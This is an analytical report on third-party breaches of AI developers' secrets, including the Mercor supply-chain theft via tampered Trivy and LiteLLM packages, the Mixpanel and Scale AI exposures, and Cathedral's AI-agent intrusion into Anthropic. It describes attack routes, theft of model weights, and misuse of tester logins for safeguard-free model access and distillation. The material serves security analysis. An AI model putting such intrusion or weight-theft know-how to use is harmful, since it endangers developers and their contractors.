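# Theft of AI Developers' Secrets from Regulators, Customers and Vendors

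## What AI developers keep secret and why they share it

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that train large AI models. Training a leading model takes months of research and a great deal of computing power, and developers publish only part of what they learn. They keep the finished model secret, as well as many of the methods and data behind it and some of what they know about its flaws. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a 2020 paper but left GPT-4's design out of its 2023 report, citing "the competitive landscape". When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that hackers, foreign states or its own staff might gain access to information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's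 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Developers also share some of this information with outsiders. They pay contractors to produce training data, rent computers from cloud companies, let large customers try a model early, and show outside testers and governments enough to judge whether a model is dangerous. Each of these is a recipient, meaning an outside body that lawfully holds a developer's secrets or has access to its unreleased models. A third-party breach is a theft or leak from systems that a recipient controls. The harm it does depends first on what was stolen or leaked.

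### What a thief could do with each kind of secret

Model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, are the most valuable secret to steal. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that a leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes. A file that large is awkward to copy unnoticed, though far from impossible. Whoever gets it has the model's abilities without the research team or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost, and can modify the model at will, with nobody monitoring how it is used. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief would need, which are computing power to run the model and the architecture, meaning the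 structure that training fills with numbers. The architecture is a weak barrier because it is small, many employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they lose value over time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million to match a year later and about $6 million a year after that. The thief also has to pay to run the model, and serving as many users as the leading developers do could cost far more than the original training. This somewhat reduces the concern about commercial rivals, but much less so for a small group that wants the model for a single attack, because it would run the model far less. The argument also assumes that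 training runs stop growing. If they keep growing, each new set of weights will be more valuable to a thief than the last.

Source code means the programs that train and run a model. A thief who already has the weights saves a lot of work by taking the code too, because the weights can't be used without software, and rebuilding that software could take a very long time if the design is unusual. Even without the weights, code shows a competitor how the developer trains and runs its models. Code is bulkier than an idea, and a complete training pipeline can be tens of thousands of lines long, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Code loses value as its methods go out of date.

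Training methods are harder to guard than code because they can be very short. Toner says that such a secret may be only a sentence or a few in an internal document or chat message, and that researchers often carry these secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. To use a stolen method, the thief has to understand it, find the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, and then train a model. The thief can then use the method again on the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. A thief without the means to use a method can still sell it to someone who has them.

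A secret method stays valuable for weeks to years. It can lose that value when a better method comes along or somebody else discovers the same one independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers the whole field, including published research, so it does not show how much secret methods are worth. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more computing power, with only a modest contribution from techniques particular to one developer. It finds that technical progress matters most below the frontier, where it lets smaller, cheaper models match existing abilities. If this is right, a stolen method would not be enough for a thief with little computing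 power to reach the frontier, but it could help that thief follow at much lower cost. Methods deserve protection either way, but the claim that a single leaked idea gives away a developer's whole lead looks too strong.

Developers train models on internet text, which anyone can collect, and on data they pay for, which they guard more closely. The paid data consists of examples that people write for particular tasks and people's ratings of competing answers. A thief with computing power can train on this data without knowing how the developer would have used it. This is why Toner worried about the 2026 breach of Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers. Toner thought much of the stolen material could probably be used to train advanced models. Developers also keep secret the instructions that tell contractors what to write and how to grade it. These instructions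 reveal what a developer wants its next model to do better, and a competitor could use them to commission similar data. The data and instructions probably stay useful until models have mastered the tasks they cover.

Unpublished test results differ in who can use them and for how long. A rival can use a benchmark score to judge how far along the next model is, until the developer publishes its own figures. Notes on how a model's safeguards work, or on how testers got past them, are more useful to a criminal, until the developer fixes the weakness. John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, also counts knowledge from testing about how to improve a model among AI trade secrets (Villasenor (2025), in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*). Such knowledge is useful in the same way as a training method, and for about as long.

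Release plans would also fit on his list. Until the developer announces a release, a competitor could use the plans to time its own launch, or an investor could trade on them.

A description of a developer's security measures helps a thief steal its other secrets, though it doesn't help anyone build a model. Villasenor's example is a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, under which developers would have reported how they protected the weights of certain large models and where their large computing clusters were. Parts of such a description stay useful to a thief for years, because a developer can change its passwords quickly but cannot move a data centre.

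The last item is access to an unreleased model rather than a document. An intruder with a tester's login can use abilities that the public does not have yet. Some testers need a version without the usual safeguards to find out the worst the model can do, and an intruder with their login would get that version too. The intruder can also save the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale. The intruder loses access when the developer cancels the login, but keeps the saved answers.

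Most distillation in the news involves no breach. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to send its models over 16 million queries. Those companies broke the terms of service of a publicly sold product, which is a different problem from stealing secrets that a developer entrusted to someone else.

### What counts as a trade secret

Copyright and patents protect software poorly, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) is broad. Almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify, whether it sits in a file, on paper or in somebody's memory. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, breaks the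 legal test into three parts:

1. The information is not generally known, and people who could profit from it cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

A developer that shares information carelessly may fail the second condition and lose the protection. In Villasenor's reading of the statute, the owner does not have to understand the secret. This matters for AI because a system can arrive at a procedure that works well but that none of its makers can explain. An engineer who changes jobs may take general skill and experience, but not the old employer's algorithms.

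### Who receives the secrets, and why

Vendors are the companies and contractors that a developer pays for work such as producing training data or testing models. A data vendor needs the developer's instructions to start, and it also holds the data it produces. A testing vendor needs to use the model before its release.

Enterprise customers mostly need only the finished service, which they use over the internet. Some want to see the next model early to adapt their own products, and they also learn roughly when it will be released. Others ask how the developer will protect the data they send. A few want to run the model on their own premises, which requires the developer to put the weights there.

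The same holds for hosting companies. A model runs only where its weights are, so a developer that rents computers has to put its weights on someone else's machines. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. Anthropic told investors that large cloud providers also compete with it with their own models. It described a fear that those providers would favour their own products in pricing and access to computing, which is not an accusation that they read its files.

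Outside researchers, many of them academics, usually query released models much as a customer would. Those who study how a model works inside want more access, as do auditors, the independent bodies that check a developer's claims about a model. An auditor with black-box access can only query the model and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal workings, which allows more powerful tests. Bucknall and colleagues list what an evaluator may need: certainty about which version is under test, a version without safeguards, some view of the training data, and details of architecture and training. They also list nearly all of this among the things developers want to keep private.

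They express the conflict in set notation. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator requires from the owner. A privacy problem exists whenever the two overlap (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The problem becomes mutual if the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to keep private. Evaluators do have such secrets, most importantly their test questions, which are no longer useful if a developer trains a model on them.

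Toner notes that what governments ought to see overlaps little with the trade secrets that matter most to competitors. Her list consists of test results, the goals that developers train their models to pursue, the reasoning behind a claim that a model is safe enough, figures on how far AI is automating AI research, and whistleblowers' reports. Villasenor wants strict limits on compulsory disclosure because hackers break into government databases. The two are partly discussing different files, and a thief would gain much less from a table of test scores than from an account of how a developer guards its weights.

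The table roughly estimates how often each recipient gets each kind of secret. The estimates are based on what each recipient's work requires, not on a count of actual transfers, and practice differs between developers. For hosting companies, a mark means the material is on their machines, whether or not their staff can read it.

| Recipient | Model weights | Source code | Training methods | Training data and instructions | Unpublished test results | Release plans | Security measures | Access to unreleased models |
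|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | rare | rare | occasional | usual | occasional | occasional | rare | occasional |
| Enterprise customers | rare | rare | rare | rare | occasional | occasional | occasional | occasional |
| Hosting companies | usual | usual | occasional | usual | occasional | occasional | usual | occasional |
| Outside researchers | rare | rare | rare | rare | occasional | rare | rare | occasional |
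| Auditors | rare | rare | occasional | occasional | usual | occasional | occasional | usual |
| Regulators | rare | rare | occasional | occasional | usual | occasional | occasional | occasional |

### How the information gets out

Nearly every account of such a theft uses three terms from computer security. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder into a computer system, so a thief who has one can look like a legitimate user. Exfiltration is copying data out of a system without permission. Breaking in is a separate step, and an intruder may manage one without the other. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they trust and use, so one compromised tool can give an attacker access to many companies at once.

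Theft does not have to be sophisticated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists about 44 ways of stealing a developer's methods. The specialists judged several feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with some professional knowledge, a few days and $1,000. These included exposed credentials, compromised software, badly configured systems and former employees. The ratings are expert opinion, not a count of incidents, and they concern developers, which have strong reasons to spend on security. A small data vendor may have less to spend and holds some of the same material. One entry in the RAND catalogue, extra and less secure copies of sensitive data, fits such a vendor well.

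## When a breach is the recipient's and not the developer's

A data vendor that loses a developer's files has suffered a third-party breach. The alternative is a developer-side breach, which is a theft or leak from systems, accounts or premises that the developer itself controls. Four questions help to establish who had control:

1. Whose machines held the secret when it got out?
2. Whose credentials did the intruder use?
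3. Did the intruder pass through the developer's systems?
4. Who had the duty to secure the systems that failed?

Usually all the answers point to the same party. When they don't, the most important fact is who controlled the system the secret was taken from. A party controls a system if it can change the settings, shut the system off and decide who may log in, even if it doesn't own the hardware.

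### Breaches on the developer's side

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public. It reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. A Reuters article carried by The Indian Express in 2026 adds that the details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI responded that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

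Another company runs Slack, a workplace messaging service, so OpenAI probably didn't own the machines that held those messages. The breach was still the developer's because OpenAI decided who could read the channels and what belonged in them.

Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026 that involved no break-in. In the first, close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to the public, including drafts about an unreleased model, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) traces the leak to a default setting that made uploaded files public. Quartz describes the software as an external tool, so its maker may share the blame for an unsafe default. But Anthropic had configured the tool, attributed the exposure to "human error", and closed off the files after Fortune pointed them out.

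Days later Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in an update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, a site for sharing software. A spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That description is fair if a breach requires an intruder, but the code still became public, so a count of how developers lose secrets has to include leaks as well as thefts.

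A developer also has to protect its offices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recording device around 30 September 2026 in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was in a USB port behind a television, hidden in toilet paper, and OpenAI, which controlled the room, concluded that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer. They say meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and technical progress, and that he had no authority to attend them. These are allegations, and the charge covers attempted as well as successful recording.

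Anthropic had anticipated this kind of spying. Its 2024 policy said it would begin searching its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Its share filing also warns that people might take jobs there under false identities to get at its secrets, CBS News reports. Thefts by employees are developer-side breaches too, since the developer hires them and decides what they can see. In January 2026, for example, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee on charges of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express.

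### Hard cases

The answers can conflict when a developer and a recipient share a system, or when one theft leads to another. The table applies the four questions to hypothetical cases.

| Case | Who controlled the machines | Whose credentials | Through the developer's systems? | Who had the duty | Type of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a rented cloud, taken with the developer's password | Developer | Developer's | Yes | Developer | Developer-side |
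| Weights on a rented cloud, taken by the host's employee | Host | Host's | No | Host | Third-party |
| Contractor's account on the developer's platform | Developer | Contractor's | Yes | Both | Developer-side |
| File stolen from a vendor | Vendor | Vendor's, or none | No | Vendor | Third-party |
| Later entry to the developer's network with the help of that file | Developer | Depends on the file | Yes | Developer | Developer-side |

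A developer that rents cloud machines usually sets its own passwords and decides which files to make public. The host looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps its customers apart. The leaked Claude Code archive sat in storage that Anthropic rented from Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code*, but by Anthropic's account the mistake was its own. If a Cloudflare employee had copied the archive instead, Anthropic could have configured everything correctly and still lost it. So a report that somebody stole weights "from the cloud" doesn't establish whether the breach was the developer's or the host's.

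A breach through a contractor's account is harder to classify. Suppose a tester carelessly reveals a password and a stranger uses it to log in to the developer's platform. A recipient caused this breach, but it is on the developer's side because the secret leaves a system that the developer controls. The developer also decided what the account could reach, whether a password alone was enough to log in, and how closely to monitor its use. The breach is the contractor's if the intruder takes over the contractor's own network and works through a connection that the developer had approved for it. The contractor then controlled the systems that failed, and the developer might have seen nothing unusual. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 raised this problem.

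If a thief copies a vendor's instructions for logging in to a developer's systems, then uses them months later to get in and take source code, two breaches have occurred. Recording only the vendor's breach would blame the vendor for the whole loss and hide the developer's failure to keep the thief out, while recording only the developer's would hide where the thief got the instructions. How quickly the vendor reports the first theft also matters, because the developer can't know to change its passwords until then.

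A real case from October 2026 is harder to classify. Cathedral, a security start-up, took part in an Anthropic programme that pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to break in and failed. They then turned to AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

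In Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*, an executive at the security company ExtraHop called this a supply-chain attack. That term describes how the intruder got in, not who controlled the systems that held the information. The names of the software makers are not public, so outsiders can't tell who ran each server. The case looks closer to a developer-side breach, because Anthropic was able to cut off Cathedral's access and switch off the affected tools. If one of the software makers controlled the servers and its own defences failed, that part of the case would be a third-party breach.

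Some supply-chain attacks don't involve a recipient of the developer's secrets. On 31 March 2026, attackers tampered with Axios, a widely used piece of software. An automated process at OpenAI then downloaded and ran the altered version. The process had access to a certificate that lets customers check that OpenAI's Mac apps are genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably didn't steal it. If they had, the breach would have been OpenAI's own, because the makers of Axios held none of its secrets.

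### What "not a breach of our systems" means

Mixpanel is an analytics company that OpenAI paid to measure how people used its website for programmers. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and copied data about some of OpenAI's users. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the breach began with a fraudulent text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker may have taken names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, and details of users' browsers and referring websites. OpenAI said the attacker got no conversations, passwords or payment details.

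Nothing on that list would help anyone build or run a model. The theft of user data can do real harm to the users, but it doesn't belong in a count of third-party breaches of developers' secrets, even though it happened at a vendor. User data can still help with a later theft. OpenAI warned that criminals might use the names and addresses to write convincing fraudulent messages, which can trick people into giving up their passwords.

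OpenAI also wrote, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems," and explained that nobody had gained unauthorised access to its infrastructure. That describes the attacker's route but doesn't settle whether OpenAI needed to share names and email addresses with an analytics company, or whether it had checked Mixpanel's security carefully enough. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, expanded its security reviews of other vendors and raised its requirements for all of them, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

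OpenAI also had to rely on Mixpanel to learn what had happened. Mixpanel noticed the attacker on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. In December it corrected its description of who was affected to include a limited number of ChatGPT users, but said it had notified everyone at the same time.

A developer could truthfully make the same statement if thieves stole its most valuable weights from a hosting company. The statement shows where the breach happened, but the harm depends on what the thieves took.

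### Reasons for the distinction, and objections to them

A breach is evidence about the defences that failed. If a thief steals from a vendor without touching the developer's network, the theft doesn't test that network's defences. So the 2023 forum intrusion should be better evidence than the Mixpanel theft of how easily a foreign state could steal weights from OpenAI's own systems.

Even when a vendor is breached, the developer chose the vendor, decided what to send and could have checked the vendor's security first, and those decisions are part of the developer's own security. Alex Stamos, who heads security at the AI company Cognition, criticized Anthropic on similar grounds after the Cathedral case. According to Inc. Russia, which relayed a Washington Post report, he thought the case exposed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers and that the company could have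 done better.

Stamos has a point, but a company can be good at protecting its own software and bad at supervising suppliers. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software suggest this, but they lasted only a few days, which is a weak test. A third-party breach is good evidence about how a developer chooses and supervises recipients, and weaker evidence about how it protects its own servers.

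A recipient can lose only the secrets it holds, while an intruder inside the developer may be able to move from one secret to the next. People familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security company, broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached that repository. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. Even so, few data vendors would hold such a broad collection of one developer's secrets.

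But some recipients hold model weights, which work just as well whether a thief takes them from a customer or the developer. A vendor that works for several developers, as Mercor did, can also expose all of them at once. By contrast, the Claude Code leak came from the developer and included no weights. Third-party breaches may be smaller on average, but where a breach happened is a poor guide to the harm in a particular case, so it is better to look at what the thief took.

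The distinction also helps identify who can fix the problem. A developer can repair its own systems, even if the work is disruptive. Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Anthropic had less control over the software in the Cathedral case. It could switch off the affected services, but it waited to use them again until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

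Here too the developer has some power, since it can send less information, demand better security or find another vendor, as OpenAI did when it dropped Mixpanel. But a developer that depends on a few cloud companies for computing power can't easily leave them, and it can't choose its regulator. If a law requires the developer to hand over files, no one can object that it chose the recipient. The regulator may also be the only party that can repair the system holding the files, though a repair won't recover copies already stolen.

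Finally, the distinction affects who must answer for the breach. The party that had the duty to secure a system should explain why it failed, and contracts and reporting laws may assign further duties. When a vendor is breached, the vendor should explain how the thief got in, and the developer should explain why the vendor had the secret and what checks it made beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could send its secrets to a cheap vendor with poor security, then excuse itself by pointing out that its own systems were never breached.

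### How three forecasting questions treat the same theft

Forecasting sites ask people to predict events, and their rules for deciding who was right can depend heavily on whose breach a theft was. Suppose Anthropic lets a bank run one of its models in the bank's own data centre. An intruder steals a bank administrator's password, logs in and copies the model's weights without touching Anthropic's network. The bank tells Anthropic, which announces the theft. This is a third-party breach by all four tests.

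Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* covers announcements made before 2027. A judge who followed its rules literally would probably resolve it to No after the bank's loss. The rules require Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to disclose "that it suffered a cyberattack" and that it believes someone stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. Anthropic has said it believes its weights were stolen, but "it" refers to the lab, and the bank suffered the cyberattack. The title mentions only weights "compromised in a cyberattack", so a lenient judge might decide on Yes. If the bank alone had announced the theft, the answer would be No under either reading.

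Another Manifold question, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*, runs until 2030 and has much longer rules. Suppose that the intruder worked for Russian intelligence, the US government said so publicly, training the model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and Anthropic's annual revenue was over $500 million. These assumptions would satisfy all the rules except the one requiring "Confirmed exfiltration from target organization". The rules define the target as a large AI developer, but the weights were stolen from a bank.

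The same rules count supply-chain attacks "if ultimately attributed to Russian actors with successful weight exfiltration". This probably doesn't cover the bank, which is Anthropic's customer and not its supplier. A theft from a cloud company that hosts Anthropic's weights would fit better, because Anthropic relies on that company. But the clause might cover only attacks in which the intruder enters through a supplier and takes the weights from the developer's own systems. No is therefore the more natural answer for the bank, and the answer for the cloud company could go either way.

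The rules also give heavy weight to a denial by the "victim organization" but don't specify whether that is the developer or the recipient. If Anthropic said that nobody had breached its systems, a hurried judge might read this as a denial that its weights had been stolen, even though they could have been stolen from a recipient.

The bank's loss clearly fits the title of Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, which requires only that the weights be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. The words "developed by" describe the AI system and don't limit where the theft happens. A bank employee posting the weights online would also fit the title. An older question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022), required the weights to become public, so a theft would not have counted if the thief kept them private.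 That question resolved to No.

Over the same period, a forecaster should therefore give the broad "stolen or leaked" wording a higher probability than either Manifold wording. The forecasts may differ because people expect some thefts to happen outside developers' own systems, even if they agree on how well developers protect those systems.

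## Vendors and contractors: stolen information and stolen access

In March 2026 thieves attacked Mercor, a data vendor whose customers included several of the largest AI developers, and stole information by copying files. In April a small group stole access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was closed to the public, reportedly with the help of something that had leaked from Mercor. The group used the model without permission and didn't need to copy anything.

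### What a data vendor's files reveal

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade examples for AI models. A developer that wants its next model to be better at tax law might order several thousand hard questions from such a company. Each question would come with a list that defines a good answer for the developer, giving the points the answer must make and a score for each. During training, the model attempts each question many times, and a grading program scores the attempts against the list. The training process then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones.

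A rival that read these files would learn that the developer was working on tax law. It could guess at the current model's weaknesses, because a developer has little reason to pay lawyers for examples of what its model already does well. It would also see how the developer turns a lawyer's judgement into a number a computer can use, which is one of the harder parts of training a model for professional work.

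The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists data selection criteria, labelling rules and training strategies among what the Mercor breach may have exposed. It argues that competitors can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it. The dataset and the method are hard to separate in the tax example, because anyone with the questions and scoring lists has the data and much of the method.

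Instructions like these are difficult to keep secret because the workers have to read them. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed personal details of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers of Mercor, which gives some idea of how many people had seen part of a project. Mercor limits what each contractor learns. Contractors often don't know whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, so one who leaked a task sheet might be unable to say which developer had ordered it. But the vendor's managers need to know, so a thief who copies their messages could find the customer's name next to the task.

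Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Someone who broke into Mercor, rather than into one of these competitors, could compare what several of them were buying and work out where they all expected to make progress.

Mercor was also growing fast, with annualised revenue rising from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, according to The Next Web. A company growing at that rate can easily take on secrets faster than it hires the staff and develops the habits to protect them, although nobody has shown that this caused the breach.

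### How the attackers reached Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws. Companies often run it automatically when they prepare a new release. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy and used it to steal credentials from the companies that ran it.

One of those companies makes LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers probably used credentials stolen through Trivy to publish two altered versions of the library on 24 March. Both appeared on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download software written in Python, and contained a hidden program that searched a computer for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers.

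The first altered version went up at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both altered versions after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff in *Security Townhall Updates*. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* cites nearly 95 million downloads of LiteLLM a month. At that rate, people and automated systems would download it about 88,000 times in an average 40 minutes, although many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions.

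After stealing credentials, TeamPCP tested which ones still worked and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of a successful test, according to an investigation by the security company Wiz described in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). A company that took a week to change its passwords was probably too late. Hartman wrote in a later update that by early April another security company, Mandiant, knew of more than 1,000 affected business systems. By then the campaign had also reached a cloud account belonging to the European Commission.

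On 31 March Mercor became the first victim to confirm publicly that the campaign had led to a breach. Its statement to the press didn't describe how the thieves got from LiteLLM to its files. Hartman relays a report that they used a stolen credential for Mercor's virtual private network, the encrypted connection staff use to reach internal systems remotely. The report may be right, since the altered versions of LiteLLM collected credentials.

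A developer could have checked Mercor's security before sending any files, but the original weakness was in Trivy, which Mercor's supplier LiteLLM depended on. Checking every supplier in such a chain isn't realistic. A developer can more easily control how much a vendor holds at any one time, since thieves can't take instructions that the vendor has already deleted.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

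Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. It also said it had acted promptly to contain the problem and had brought in outside investigators, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about what the thieves had taken.

The large numbers in news reports come from the thieves. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, announced that it had Mercor's data and put it up for auction. Security researchers think Lapsus$ was working with TeamPCP, but Nolan notes that it wasn't clear how the gang had obtained the data. Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes, which Hartman breaks down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms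 security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that the gang claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes".

The four-terabyte figure comes from the seller, and an extortionist has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Some later coverage nonetheless treats the figure as established fact.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how much the thieves learned about AI developers. Interviews and identity documents make up more than 70 per cent of the total. Their theft could do lasting damage to the contractors, but a passport scan doesn't help train a model. The source code was for Mercor's own platform. A few megabytes of grading rules could be more useful to a competitor than the rest of the data, but nothing on the itemised list clearly refers to them.

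Reporters saw a small part of the material, in samples that Lapsus$ published. TechCrunch found what appeared to be Slack messages, records from an internal issue tracker, and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The Slack messages are the most suggestive because TechInformed found that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools its projects use. A large enough collection of Mercor's messages would therefore probably include customers' instructions, but TechCrunch's description of the samples does not mention any. According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets and secret projects had leaked are unconfirmed.

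The lawsuits allege that the stolen material also included screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). If Mercor's software took the screenshots while contractors worked on a customer's tasks, the images could show those tasks. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the suits.

### How the customers reacted, and whether a rival gained

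Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, Wired reported in early April. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause and an investigation to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also investigated but continued its projects with Mercor. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure by 4 April, when The Next Web described the companies' reactions, and Google was reportedly still working out what it might have lost.

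Meta and OpenAI may have had different amounts at stake, or may have judged Mercor's repairs differently. A pause protects only future secrets, because the thieves keep what they have already copied. It makes sense if the customer doubts that the intruders are gone, but a customer confident that they are gone would lose time and training data for no benefit.

Contractors quickly sued Mercor, with the first class action on 1 April accusing the company of failing to protect personal data. Futurism counted five suits by mid-April, and PYMNTS reported at least seven by 23 April. These suits mainly concern the contractors' privacy rather than the developers' secrets. What a vendor owes a developer after a theft is a separate legal question.

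The breach doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's value. In July the company was in early talks about an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, but Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach, according to the article's headline. Losing a customer of that size is a real penalty, but a vendor that can still double its valuation afterward has less commercial reason to spend heavily on security than its customers might hope.

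No competitor is publicly known to have gained from the stolen files, but that is only weak evidence that none did. Buyers at criminal auctions don't announce their purchases, and training on stolen questions would make a model somewhat better at answering such questions, just as training on purchased ones would. The victims also have little reason to comment, since confirming that a leaked file was genuine would help a thief judge its value. Mercor said it was passing its investigators' findings directly to those affected, so the developers may know much more than the public does.

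The gain may also not have been large. A buyer would have to find the useful files among terabytes of interviews, and then have the computing power to train on them. The best-placed buyers are other large developers, which would risk lawsuits and criminal charges if they were caught. A developer beyond the reach of US courts would run less risk. Toner's concern that much of the material could probably help to train advanced models is therefore reasonable as a claim about what could happen, but nobody has yet shown publicly that anyone has used it that way.

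### Documents that anyone with the link could open

A vendor can also expose this kind of material without being hacked. Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor's, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read, a system that contractors called "incredibly janky". Business Insider reporters found the files in 2025 and reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files included internal instructions and training data, and at least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

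This exposure was smaller than the Mercor theft but easier to interpret. Reporters read the documents and could say what kind of material they were, whereas the most valuable part of the stolen Mercor data can still only be inferred. Mercor's customers do know, however, that a criminal gang has the data, or at least claims to. When a document is open to anyone with the link, its owner may never learn who read it. The reporters are the only publicly known outside readers, but others may have read the documents before them.

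Some of the files were also editable, so a stranger who found one could have changed the instructions that contractors were following. The contractors might then have produced bad training data without noticing. Nobody has reported that this happened. A vendor that checks only whether its files have leaked could miss this kind of tampering.

The cause was probably convenience. A vendor with thousands of temporary workers has to get instructions to all of them, and a public link is easier than giving each person an account and removing it when the project ends.

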